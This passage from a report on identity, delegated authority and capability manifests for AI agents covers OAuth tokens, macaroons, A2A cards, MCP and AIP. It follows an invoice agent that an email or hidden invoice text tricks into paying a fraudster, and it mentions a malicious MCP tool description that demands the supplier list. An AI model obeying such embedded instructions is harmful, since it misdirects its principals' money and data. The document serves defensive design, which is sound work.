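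Agents without hardware can still join Drake's registry at the lowest of five trust tiers and build a reputation. But a bank that accepted only the top two tiers would shut out an honest agent because of the machine it runs on. Whoever governs the registry would also decide which chip manufacturers to trust and which companies may register agents. Drake proposes competing registrars and a governing body with members from industry, government, universities and civil society, which would spread this power but not remove it. Drake is affiliated with 1id.com, a service that enrols agents, and so has a commercial interest in the proposal.

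Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An intermediary checks who the person is and that she hasn't had one before, then signs her new pseudonym without seeing it. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary knows she has a pseudonym but not which one, and the community knows her record but not her real name. To start again, she would have to borrow somebody else's identity.

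Moore (2018) draws a distinction that partly answers the objection that permanent names lead to surveillance. An identity's durability is how hard it is to change, and its connectedness is how far other people can link a person's conduct across settings. A company could give its agent one permanent name for dealing with the bank and another for dealing with suppliers. The bank and each supplier would have a full record of the agent's dealings with them, but the bank would not learn of a fraud against a supplier. Drake's design makes such separation harder because a security device's fingerprint is the same everywhere, so two services that both hold it can tell they are dealing with the same machine.

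The record of an agent's conduct has to be linked to its owner, because a company can always create another agent, even if each agent can obtain only one identifier. The owner is harder to replace. If three agents from the same company have paid false invoices, a supplier has reason to be careful with the fourth.

### When the agent changes

Suppose that after six good weeks the vendor replaces the language model that invoice-agent-0417 runs on. The name, owner and permissions stay the same, but the company has never tested this combination of model and prompt.

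In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose using a cryptographic fingerprint of an agent's program as its identifier, so that an agent with changed code counts as a different agent. The agent must produce a zero-knowledge proof that the program it is running is the registered one. They require this proof because a key shows only that somebody possesses it, so an attacker could replace the program and keep using the same key.

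Chan and colleagues change only part of the identifier. The system part gets a new value when the model is replaced or trained further, and after further training they also want a link back to the original. A saved session keeps its identifier when a user reloads it. If the user asks for a different answer and continues both versions of the conversation, each branch gets a new identifier and a link to their common ancestor.

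Microsoft and Drake keep an agent's identifier the same when its software changes. Microsoft's identity record has no field for the model or the prompt, so a supplier's system could not detect from the record that the vendor had replaced the model.

An identity that changes with the program stops an untested agent from quietly inheriting an old approval, but the company must then update every permission table and block list after a routine bug fix. More seriously, an operator with a bad record could get a new identity by making a trivial edit, the same problem that easily replaced pseudonyms create. Links to earlier versions would prevent this only if operators could not leave them out.

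A stable name works better if the agent also supplies fresh attestation, which is signed evidence of what it is running now, such as the model version and fingerprints of its prompt and tool list. Others can then use the name to find the agent's record and the attestation to check whether the agent has changed since it earned that record. A fraud should stay on the record after an upgrade, but freedom earned through good conduct should lapse until somebody has tested the new version. In the company's case, the upgraded agent would keep its name but need approval for its payments again.

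This depends on the company finding out about the upgrade. If the agent uses a model on the vendor's computers, the company may not be able to detect a change to the model from a fingerprint of its own program. Published documents can also be out of date. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document describing the model and its tests.

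Changes to the prompt or tools call for similar treatment, and some certificates of an agent's abilities become invalid when its tools change. A small edit, such as giving the agent a tool for editing supplier records, can matter more than a new model. If the company turns the invoice agent into one that screens job applicants, it should retire the name and choose another, because a record of paying invoices is almost no evidence of how the agent will do the new job.

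Copies of an agent share a history up to the moment of copying and need separate instance numbers afterwards. If copy 2 obeys the bookkeeper's email, the company should also suspend copy 1, which would probably do the same. But if an intruder has tampered with the machine running copy 2, copy 1 may be safe to leave running. A copy that goes to another company should get a new name and a link to the original, because its new owner can change it.

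Short-lived sub-agents each need an identifier and a link to the agent that created them. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates sub-agents, possibly with several providers, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each caller's identifier, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Investigators can't trace the calls this way if the user chooses providers that don't issue identifiers or runs the agents on a private computer, unless the telephone company refuses callers without identifiers. A user can also paste the contents of an old session into a new one, which leaves no link between the two.

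### Who answers for the agent

The four proposals also differ on whom an investigator would find at the end of those links.

| Proposal | What the identifier attaches to | After a change of model or program | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | A session with one user | The system part changes | The organisation running the system, with the user's identity added only where the stakes are high |
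| Lin and colleagues | A particular program | A changed program gets a new identifier | A verified person |
| Drake | An enrolled agent, tied to a device if it has one | The identifier stays the same | Nobody need be named |
| Microsoft | A registered agent | The identifier stays the same | A human sponsor |

Several people or companies could be the owner, and each can answer only for what they control. After the Harlow Print fraud, the model's developer can explain what it did to stop the model from obeying instructions in emails. The deployer, the company running the agent, can explain why it required no further check on a new bank account. The user who approved the invoice can confirm that Harlow Print was owed £4,200. The finance manager, as the agent's sponsor, can explain why it had the right to pay, and can suspend it. The company should therefore record in its file what the agent's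 named owner is responsible for.

Drake's draft is designed for agents that may have no responsible human operator. Such an agent could still have a long public record, but Harlow Print would have nobody to ask for its money. A bad record is also a weak deterrent if nobody loses anything by it. Lin and colleagues argue instead that software cannot legally bear liability, so its actions must be traceable to a person or an organisation. Their view is the safer starting point for an agent that makes payments.

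An agent's record can name an accountable person whose identity nobody has checked. Microsoft's specification requires every agent to have a human sponsor, but the sponsor's email address need only contain an "@". The sponsor is marked as unverified by default, although the specification recommends verification before an agent's score rises above the standard tier. Chan and colleagues warn that weak identity systems could lead to false accusations against people who lack the resources to defend themselves, so they advise against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence.

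Lin and colleagues make the link to a person much stronger. The agent checks its operator's biometrics, such as a face or fingerprint, and a public blockchain record connects the agent to a person whose identity has been verified, without revealing personal details. This could show that the finance manager herself had started the agent, but it would not have prevented the fraud, which began with an email that arrived afterwards.

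A stronger link to a person also increases the risk to privacy. Chan and colleagues point out that services could use agents' identifiers to follow people around the internet, as they do with cookies, and could rank users unfairly. Criminals might steal a provider's list of who owns which agent, or a government might demand it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) asks how to stop attackers from using identifiers to target particular agents and their users. For instance, an attacker who knows that invoice-agent-0417 pays the bills could send it a false one.

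An outsider seldom needs the sponsor's name. Harlow Print needs to know which company runs the agent, but the company can keep the finance manager's name in its own records. An individual's personal assistant could use a pseudonym, with the real name available only through a legal process. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with identifiers and would still let agents without them use services, perhaps at a slower rate. They think the case for identifiers is strongest for agents that make financial transactions or contact people, so the invoice agent is a good candidate.

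If the finance manager resigns, the company has to find every agent that still names her as owner. Microsoft's registry would help because it can list all the agents under one sponsor's address, and sub-agents should appear too because they inherit that address. But the registry isn't required to support moving an agent to a new sponsor. Binding the agent's identity to the organisation, as SpruceID recommends, keeps the company accountable when the named person changes. The company should suspend the agent until her successor accepts responsibility, because unmonitored payments are a bigger risk than some late invoices.

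Even a verified link to a current employee doesn't establish legal authority. The manager's signature on the agent's record shows that somebody used her key to approve it. Her employer may have allowed her to spend £50,000 without allowing her to hand spending decisions to software. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls this kind of problem a "legal attribution gap". Current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

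The paper cites two 2024 cases about responsibility for automated systems. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an agent of the employers using it, without deciding who was liable. In both cases everyone knew whose software it was, but the parties still disagreed about who was responsible for what it did. If Harlow Print sued over its £4,200, it could use a permanent identifier and a named owner to find the right company, but a court would still have to decide who should bear the loss.

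## Protocol design: how credentials carry limited authority from a person to an agent

The payment system checked a credential and accepted the agent's request before any dispute over Harlow Print's £4,200 could reach a court. Protocol specifications define what such a credential contains and how each system must check it. They are good evidence of what a correct implementation will do, such as refuse expired tokens if the specification requires it. But they can't show how many companies follow them, or how a language model will use a token it holds legitimately.

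### Four ways to give an agent access

The company could connect the invoice agent to the payment system in any of these ways.

| Arrangement | What the payment log would record | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's password | The finance manager paid | Everything she can do, until she changes the password |
| A static key | Somebody used the accounts department's key | Whatever the key permits, until somebody cancels it |
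| The agent's own workload identity | invoice-agent-0417 paid | Everything the agent can do, until the identity document expires |
| A delegated token | invoice-agent-0417 paid on the finance manager's behalf | What that one token permits, until it expires |

If the agent logged in with the manager's password, the log would attribute every payment to her, even one caused by a malicious invoice. *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), by a group of practitioners from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls this kind of credential sharing the most pressing security threat to AI agents. Members of the group report that AI assistants at private equity firms log in to email as partners to research acquisitions, and that agents at insurers decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. They name no firms and give no counts, so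 the reports show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

A company can at least issue a static key that doesn't give access to payroll. But if several programs share the key, nobody can tell from the log which of them made a payment. Companies can't always avoid static keys. According to the OpenID Foundation group, most language model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required them for direct access to their models as of March 2026.

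A workload identity belongs to a piece of running software. The best-known standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which the OpenID Foundation paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends as a model for agents. A companion program called SPIRE checks where and how the agent is running, then issues a short-lived identity document and replaces it automatically, so nobody has to paste a secret into the agent's settings. A payment system that receives the document still has to look up what the agent may do. The document also doesn't show whom the agent is acting for, which matters if one agent pays bills for six departments.

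A delegated token identifies the person the agent is acting for, which a workload identity alone does not. The agent can use its workload identity to authenticate itself when it requests the token. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes an invoice agent much like this one that presents both its own credentials and a token naming the user.

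### One payment through token exchange

OAuth is a widely used framework that lets a person give an application limited access to her accounts without sharing her password. An authorization server checks who is asking and issues tokens that grant this access. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), an extension to OAuth, defines how a program can trade one token for another.

1. The finance manager logs in and approves the agent's access. The authorization server issues a token that represents her.
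2. The agent uses its workload identity to obtain a token that represents itself.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for a new one to use at the payment system.
4. The server validates both tokens and checks whether company policy lets this agent act for this manager.
5. The server issues the new token, and the agent presents it with the payment request.
6. The payment system checks the server's signature and the token's fields, then accepts or refuses the request.

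The new token might contain these fields.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | finance-manager | The person the agent is acting for |
| act (actor) | invoice-agent-0417 | The party making the request |
| aud (audience) | payment-system | The service that should accept the token |
| scope | payments:send | The kind of action it permits |
| exp (expiry) | 10:15 today | When it stops working |

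The payroll system should refuse this token at any time, and the payment system should refuse it after 10:15.

The token exchange standard, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, also allows the server to issue a token that names only the manager, which they call impersonation. The payment system's log then doesn't show that an agent was involved, just as with a shared password, although the token can still be narrow in scope and short-lived. Whether the server names the agent depends on its configuration, so a company can use token exchange correctly and still have logs that don't show when its agents acted. South wants explicit delegation to replace impersonation, and cites an earlier paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), in support.

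A badly framed request can also give an agent too much authority. The invoice agent needs to read supplier records and write payments. If it requests a single token with the scopes "read" and "write" at both services, it is asking for every combination of scope and service, including the right to edit supplier records. It should instead request two tokens, one to read supplier records and one to write payments.

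### Why earlier agents in the chain don't count

Suppose the invoice agent passes the £1,200 job to a sub-agent, payment-agent-0932, which exchanges the token for a new one. The new token still names the finance manager as the subject, but the actor is now payment-agent-0932. The actor field also contains a nested entry for invoice-agent-0417. Under the standard, the payment system must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and may treat earlier actors only as information.

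One reason for this rule is that the invoice agent isn't making the new request. If the payment system gave the sub-agent extra rights because a trusted agent appeared in its history, any program that the trusted agent called could use those rights, which would create another confused deputy. The payment system also has to rely on the authorization server to have recorded the history correctly, because the standard doesn't require each actor to sign its own step.

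The rule is inconvenient when a company wants to refuse a request because of its history. If security staff have just suspended invoice-agent-0417, they may want to block every payment that passed through it. The standard doesn't let the payment system use the nested entries to do this, so the authorization server has to refuse the exchange before the sub-agent gets its token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six formats for preserving and validating the chain. The June draft is an individual proposal that expires in December 2026 unless renewed.

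### Payment limits and stolen tokens

The scope "payments:send" has no room for an amount. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a structured field that does. Following their example of a bank transfer, the token for Harlow Print's invoice could include:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "1200.00"},
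  "creditorName": "Harlow Print",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "[account on file]"}
}]
```

Like a capability token for a single payment, this token would stop the bookkeeper's fraud, as long as the approval system supplies the account number. If the agent fills in the number after reading the bookkeeper's email, the server might issue a valid token for his account.

A general limit of £5,000 takes more work, because the standard leaves the meaning of these fields to each service. The company would have to define a field for the maximum amount, and the authorization server and the payment system would have to interpret it the same way. Lodderstedt and colleagues require the server to reject fields it doesn't recognise, which is safer than ignoring a limit, but they offer no standard way to tell whether one set of details permits less than another. To tell whether a £1,200 limit is stricter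 than a £5,000 one, for example, the server has to know whether the larger figure limits each payment or a whole day's spending. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes a way for programs to look up information about the fields, which companies currently have to agree on separately.

The manager could approve every payment herself, but she would probably stop reading the details after the first few dozen. South and the OpenID Foundation group both recommend setting rules in advance for routine actions. For an unusual payment, the server can send an approval request to the manager's phone while the agent continues other work.

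A token with precise permissions can still be stolen, and an ordinary bearer token works for anyone who presents it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), another OAuth standard, ties the token to a cryptographic key. The agent keeps the private key, and the server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token. With each request, the agent signs a short message containing the time, a single-use number, the type and address of the request, and a fingerprint of the token. Someone who finds the token in a log file can't produce that signature. South notes that the OpenID Foundation's security profile for high-risk financial services requires this kind of protection.

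DPoP's signed message doesn't cover the body of the request, where the amount usually is, so a compromised program between the agent and the payment system might change the amount. An intruder who controls the agent's computer may also be able to use the private key. Storing the key in protected hardware, as the OpenID Foundation group recommends, makes it harder to copy but may not stop the intruder from using it on that machine. DPoP also doesn't protect against prompt injection, because the misled agent signs the harmful request itself.

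### Narrowing a token without asking the server

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server for every narrower token. This keeps policy in one place, but it adds delay, and delegation stops if the server is unavailable. South suggests that networks of agents from different organisations may need formats such as macaroons (2014), which let a holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer.

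Macaroons use a keyed hash, H(k, m), which turns a key k and a message m into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the code for a new message, and the code doesn't reveal the key. The payment system keeps a secret key K and issues a token with an identifier n and the code:

s₀ = H(K, n)

To add a restriction c₁, the holder of the token uses s₀ as the key for the next hash:

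s₁ = H(s₀, c₁)

The holder passes on n, c₁ and s₁ but withholds s₀. The next holder can add c₂ by computing s₂ = H(s₁, c₂), and so on. When someone presents the token, the payment system repeats the whole calculation from K and compares the result with the final code. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

Suppose the payment system gives the finance manager a token with the restriction "at most £50,000 per payment". She adds "under £5,000" and gives the narrower token to the invoice agent. The agent adds "£1,200 for Harlow Print's invoice 831, to the account on file" and passes it to payment-agent-0932.

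| Holder | Restrictions | Code | What the token permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | c₁ | s₁ | Payments up to £50,000 |
| invoice-agent-0417 | c₁, c₂ | s₂ | Payments under £5,000 |
| payment-agent-0932 | c₁, c₂, c₃ | s₃ | £1,200 for invoice 831 |

If Cᵢ is the set of payments that satisfy restriction cᵢ, the sub-agent can make only the payments in C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃. Adding another restriction can shrink this set but can't enlarge it.

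To try to pay £4,000, the sub-agent could delete c₃ from its token. The payment system would then require the code s₂, which the sub-agent doesn't have and can't work out from s₃. The sub-agent could instead add a restriction of "at most £50,000". The resulting code would be valid, but the payment would fail because c₃ would still apply.

Even with the hash, the sub-agent could overspend by presenting the same token twice, so the payment system has to record that it has already paid invoice 831. Sub-agents could also exceed the limit together. If the invoice agent had £5,000 to spend for the day, it could give two sub-agents tokens for £5,000 each. Neither token would allow more than the agent's own, but together they would permit £10,000 unless the payment system counted all spending under the original identifier.

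With token exchange, the authorization server's policy determines whether authority narrows. The Coalition for Secure AI forbids any step from granting more authority than the delegating party holds, and recommends that authority shrink at each step and that companies limit the number of steps. A server with a faulty policy could still exchange a £5,000 token for a £50,000 one. A macaroon rules out that error, but if the manager forgets to add c₂, the agent gets her full £50,000 limit.

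### Cancelling what somebody has delegated

Suppose the agent obtains a payment token at 10:00 that is valid until 10:15, and the manager withdraws her approval at 10:02. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, exchanging the manager's token for the agent's creates no lasting link between the two. Cancelling the manager's token therefore doesn't automatically cancel the agent's, and the payment system may keep accepting the agent's token for another 13 minutes.

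An agent that sent one £4,900 payment every second could spend £3.8 million in about 13 minutes. South argues that expiry times alone don't suit fast-moving agents well, and suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A limit of ten payments would cap the loss at £49,000.

Shorter token lifetimes also help. The OpenID Foundation group wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends seconds to minutes for delegated tokens. Yet members of the OpenID Foundation group have seen companies store four-month tokens for agents. The exchange standard doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the security characteristics of tokens to other documents.

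To make cancellation take effect sooner, the payment system can check the token with the authorization server before each payment, or the server can send notices when it cancels a token. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard format for these notices. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that cancelling a delegation also cancel every token that came from it, but this works only if each service receives the notice and acts on it. For payments, checking each time seems worth the short delay.

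Tokens that agents narrow by themselves are harder to cancel, because the authorization server may have no record of them. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved. If the payment system checks all the tokens itself, it can reject every macaroon with a given identifier. But in the £1,200 example, that would also cancel the manager's own token, so she would need a separate token for each agent.

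### Delegation between organisations

South concludes that current OAuth frameworks work well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and the user is present, but may fall short when it crosses organisations or works alone for long periods. Suppose the invoice agent has to pay through the company's bank. The bank can't inspect the company's computers, so it has little reason to rely on a SPIFFE identity issued there. A draft IETF design called identity chaining would let the agent get a token from the company's authorization server and exchange it at the bank's authorization server for one that the bank's systems accept. The new token would still identify both the manager and the agent.

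The bank must first decide to trust the company's server. According to the OpenID Foundation group, companies often handle this with manual lists of approved parties and keys. The group prefers OpenID Federation, in which an organisation that both sides trust vouches for each server through signed records. That preference is unsurprising because OpenID Federation is the foundation's own standard, but manual lists would be hard to maintain if the agent dealt with hundreds of banks and suppliers.

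Information can disappear as a request passes between agents. The OpenID Foundation group describes a request that goes from a person to a personal agent, then a specialised agent, then an external service, which may learn only that the request came from "Agent D". For systems inside one organisation, *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that stays with a request from start to finish. When a request arrives, the company's gateway exchanges the incoming token for a transaction token that identifies the user or program and can include details such as the invoice number and amount. Each internal service can check the token's signature, so a compromised service can't change those details unnoticed. If company policy allows, the new token may outlive the one it replaced, which gives the company another token to cancel.

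Transaction Tokens are not yet a standard. The working group aims to submit the July 2026 draft for approval in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would add separate fields for the agent and for the person or system that started it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to describe actors in several kinds of token, because existing specifications lack one. Both are individual drafts that expire in November 2026 unless renewed. *Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) reports an open-source implementation of the two designs in its title, which is evidence that programmers can build them but not that companies use them.

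Companies can improve their logs without waiting for these drafts. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording the following for each significant action: the agent, the user, the permission used, the decision and its reason, the policy version, and a number that links related events. An auditor could use these entries to trace the £1,200 from the sub-agent to the invoice agent and then to the manager.

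### What a narrow token still permits

A valid token shows that a manager delegated certain actions to an agent, but she may not want it to take a particular one. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample policy, an invoice agent may make a payment if it is acting for an accounts analyst, the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and the risk score is below 70. Suppose Harlow Print, an approved supplier, does £1,200 of work but sends a bill for £4,800, with hidden text that causes the agent to ignore the original order. If the risk score stays below 70, the payment meets every condition. A token for exactly £4,800 wouldn't prevent the overpayment if the approval system had accepted the inflated bill.

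The same problem arises when an agent only reads data. South imagines a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent can read salaries because the officer can, so it might reveal them to colleagues who have no right to see them. Every request to the salary file would be properly authorised, and even a token that let the agent read only that file, once, would not stop it from posting the salaries in the channel. The company could limit the agent to information that everyone in the channel may see, but South finds no standard method for this, since OAuth's designers had in mind a program acting for one person.

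## Protocol design: what a capability manifest can establish

The entries in a capability manifest can look like the scopes in a token. "Sends payments" in the invoice agent's manifest and "payments:send" in its token describe the same action, but a developer wrote the manifest and the company's authorization server issued the token. A system that treats manifest entries as permissions lets developers decide what their own agents may do.

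### A description, a request or a grant

An entry such as "edits supplier records" can have three meanings.

| Reading | What the entry means | Who can make it | What the records system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The agent has a tool for editing the records | The developer or operator | Nothing |
| Request | The developer wants the company to allow such edits | The developer or operator | Pass the question to whoever controls the records |
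| Grant | The company allows such edits | Somebody with the authority to allow them | Accept the edits, within any limits |

The company might install a setup program that gives each new agent whatever access its manifest lists. The vendor sells the invoice agent to many customers, some of whom use it to update supplier records, so the manifest accurately includes "edits supplier records". The setup program would then give the agent a right that the finance manager never meant it to have, and the agent could act on the bookkeeper's email and change Harlow Print's account on file without the clerk's help. A dishonest vendor could add payroll to the list and get access to that as well.

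### Agent Cards in A2A

Version 1.0 of A2A was in use by August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, though a request without a version header still counts as version 0.3. *A2A agent cards*, a third-party guide from specification.website, lists the Agent Card's fields. The invoice agent's card might look like this.

| Field | Example | What it tells a caller |
|---|---|---|
| name, description, version | "Invoice agent", "Pays approved invoices", 2.1 | What the publisher calls the agent |
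| supportedInterfaces | A web address and a protocol version | Where and how to contact it |
| capabilities | Push notifications: yes | Which features of A2A it supports |
| defaultInputModes, defaultOutputModes | PDF, text | Which formats it handles |
| skills | "Pay invoice", with an ID, a description and tags | Which tasks the publisher says it performs |
| provider, security schemes, signatures (all optional) | The company's name, OAuth, a digital signature | Who publishes it, how to log in to it, and who signed the card |

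The "capabilities" field in Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* covers features such as streaming and push notifications, so readers can't tell from it whether the agent can move money. The security schemes specify how other programs authenticate to the agent, but not what the agent may do elsewhere.

Skills come closer to a list of abilities, but a skill is a task and may involve several tools. A skill called "Pay invoice" doesn't show that the agent can also send email. This is intentional, as the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together based on declared capabilities without sharing their tool implementations. Storyteq, a software company that uses the cards, tells developers not to expect fields for tools or permissions, because a separate key controls each agent's access to tools. The public card may not list every skill either, since Google Cloud's field list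 includes a flag for an extended card that authenticated callers can request.

An Agent Card is therefore a description. It can help another company's agent find the invoice agent and send it a bill in the right format, but the bank should ignore it when deciding whether to release a payment.

### Tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers the tools, and the agent's software, called the client, requests a list of them. In the November 2025 version of the specification, each entry has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema that defines the inputs the tool accepts. An entry can also define the tool's outputs and include annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour.

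| Annotation | What it suggests about the tool | If the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | It doesn't change anything | Assume that it may |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may delete or overwrite data | Assume that they may |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | Assume that it may |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside systems, such as the web | Assume that it does |

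The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Otherwise, if a client skips human approval for read-only tools, a malicious server could avoid approval by labelling a payment tool read-only. The protocol can't determine which servers deserve trust, so the company has to decide. *AI Identity* notes that MCP deliberately leaves identity out of scope, although it supports OAuth for access control.

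The ordinary-language description also exposes the agent to prompt injection, because the model reads it. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, points out that a language model processes tool definitions the same way it processes users' messages. A server could describe its currency converter as a tool that works only if the agent first sends it the supplier list, and the agent might obey.

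### A manifest that is a grant

The draft *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) defines a Capability Manifest as a signed document that states the permissions someone has granted to an agent. It keeps this document separate from the agent's credential and from the record of delegation.

| Object | Who signs it | What it states |
|---|---|---|
| Credential Token | The agent | This agent wants to use these scopes at this service, until this time |
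| Principal Token | The person or organisation the agent acts for, or a parent agent | This party has delegated authority to this agent |
| Capability Manifest | The party that granted the permissions | This agent holds these permissions, within these limits |

The manifest contains its own identifier, the agent's identifier, the name of the party that granted the permissions, a version number, issue and expiry dates, the permissions themselves, a signature, and a reference to the signing key. Every update needs a new manifest identifier and a higher version number. For the invoice agent, the finance manager could sign a manifest that permits individual transactions up to a maximum amount.

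The agent signs its own Credential Token, so it can ask for a scope it doesn't have. In the April version of the draft, Singla therefore requires the service to fetch the manifest, verify its signature and expiry date, and reject the token if it contains any scope that the manifest lacks. Requests for permission have their own format. The developer sends a list of requested capabilities to software that the manager controls, and she can approve all, some or none of them.

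AIP thus includes a request and a grant, but no inventory of the agent's tools. The identity record lists the model and its provider, and can include a hash of the model, but it doesn't show whether the agent has a tool for editing supplier records. The draft also leaves preventing prompt injection to other systems, though it lets the company revoke an agent's identity quickly once somebody notices an attack.

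The fourth and current version dates from June 2026 and expires on 12 December. It is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted, although Singla intends it to become a standard. Its name can be confusing because Cao and Arango Gutierrez (2026) use the same title, *Agent Identity Protocol*, for a different design. Fane calls a third design "OpenA2A AIP" because other drafts already use the abbreviation.

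### What a signature adds

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key signed this exact text. If the company already knows whose key it is, the signature identifies who made the claim and shows that nobody has altered it since. Without signatures, an intruder on the vendor's website could change the invoice agent's card, and its readers might not notice.

The signature doesn't show that the claim is true or complete. If the vendor leaves the email tool off a list and signs it, the signature will still verify. It will also verify next month, after the vendor has added a tool for editing supplier records, unless the list has expired. AIP's manifests must have an expiry date. Signatures on Agent Cards are optional, and *AI Identity* describes them as protecting only the card's integrity.

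A signature matters more on a grant of permission than on a description of an agent. When the finance manager signs a permission to pay, her signature helps create that permission, if she has the authority to give it. A vendor's signature on the statement "this agent cannot edit supplier records" doesn't change what the agent can do. An independent tester's signature would be better evidence than the vendor's, but only about the version they tested.

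### Why a manifest can only remove authority

Suppose the invoice agent's manifest omits "edit supplier records" but its token allows such edits. The agent may have no tool for this and so not need the permission. The manifest may also be out of date, or the vendor may have hidden the tool. In each case, the company can safely start by removing the permission. If the agent does need it, some work will stop until somebody corrects the manifest and the manager approves the edits. If the company leaves the permission in place, someone who steals the token could use it, and so could a tool added later.

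In the reverse case, the manifest lists "edit supplier records" but the token doesn't allow it. The records system should refuse any edit, even if the agent is capable of making one. The mismatch may be a reason to ask the manager whether she wants the agent to have this permission. If she agrees, her decision creates the permission.

The rule can be written with two sets. Let G be the actions that people with the necessary authority have granted to the agent, and M the actions that its manifest lists. A system that uses the manifest only as a restriction permits:

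G ∩ M

The system permits only actions that the company has allowed (G) and the manifest also lists (M), so a false entry has no effect, and a missing entry blocks an action that the company had allowed. If the system instead permitted everything in either set, G ∪ M, whoever wrote the manifest could gain any permission by adding a line. A description or request can therefore only justify removing authority.

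AIP's manifest can add authority because someone entitled to grant the permissions has signed it, which places it in G. The draft applies the intersection rule to overlays, its term for extra restrictions on a particular piece of work. In the April version, a service combines the manifest with every overlay that applies and takes the stricter value each time, so overlays can only narrow the grant, like the restrictions on a macaroon.

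Removing permissions can still do harm. If an attacker deleted "cancel payment" from the invoice agent's manifest, the agent could send money but not stop a payment it had made by mistake. The company should therefore protect against tampering even if it uses the manifest only to restrict the agent.

### The capability-identity gap

The intersection rule stops a new tool from acquiring new permissions, but the tool can still use the permissions the agent already has. Zhou describes an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code that picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its name, key and certificate remain valid, although it can now do something that nobody considered when approving it. Zhou calls this the capability-identity gap. Lin and colleagues propose fingerprinting an agent's program, but that wouldn't close the gap, because the program stays the same when the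 agent discovers a tool through MCP.

Zhou's solution is to put a hash of the tool list in the certificate.

1. The issuer records the identifier, version, code hash and permissions of each tool.
2. It arranges the list in a standard form, computes a hash of the result, and includes that hash in the agent's signed certificate, which also names the model.
3. When the agent asks for access, the verifier computes the same hash from the tools the agent has now.
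4. If the two hashes differ, the verifier refuses access.
5. A person or organisation reviews the new list and, if satisfied, authorises a new certificate.

The condition for access is:

SHA-256(current tool list) = SHA-256(approved tool list)

Adding a tool for editing supplier records would change the hash on the left, and the invoice agent would have to stop paying bills until somebody reviewed the tool. New conversations and memories don't affect the hash, so the agent can keep reading invoices without a new certificate. The bookkeeper's email wouldn't change the hash either, so it would pass this check.

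The check also needs an accurate list of current tools. An intruder who controlled the agent's computer could add a tool and submit the old list. Zhou demonstrates the design with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its MCP tools. The proxy would not detect a tool that the agent reached by another route. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the name, version and public interface, so the provider could rewrite the tool without changing the hash.

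A correct tool list doesn't show that the declared model produced the agent's output. To check this, an auditor reruns the declared model with the recorded input and settings and compares the new output with the original. The similarity score is the number of characters that match at the same positions, divided by the length of the longer text. The agent's certificate can declare exact reproducibility, a score above a threshold, or no reproducibility.

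Each exchange between agents also produces an entry in a ledger. The entry contains hashes of the input, the output, both agents' certificates and the previous entry, and both parties sign it. If somebody alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. The ledger doesn't store the messages themselves, so the company has to keep them for an investigator to check against the hashes. Zhou also assumes that the ledger's operator won't leave out entries or change their order.

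### Zhou's tests

Zhou, who works at Genupixel Technology, built a pipeline in which one agent coordinates four others, using real calls to Claude models. The system raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls, and its checks added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds. It also detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged, which included adding a tool, replacing a tool's code and altering the ledger. Neither OAuth alone nor ordinary activity logs detected any of them.

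These results show that the checks work as designed and take little time. They are weaker evidence of security, because Zhou devised both the checks and the attacks. The attack that only replay could catch replaced the agent's output so completely that no characters matched, against a threshold of 85%, and a dishonest operator would try something less obvious.

Replay relies on models giving similar answers to the same question, so Zhou measured this for nine models from seven providers. The test used 100 prompts with the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at zero.

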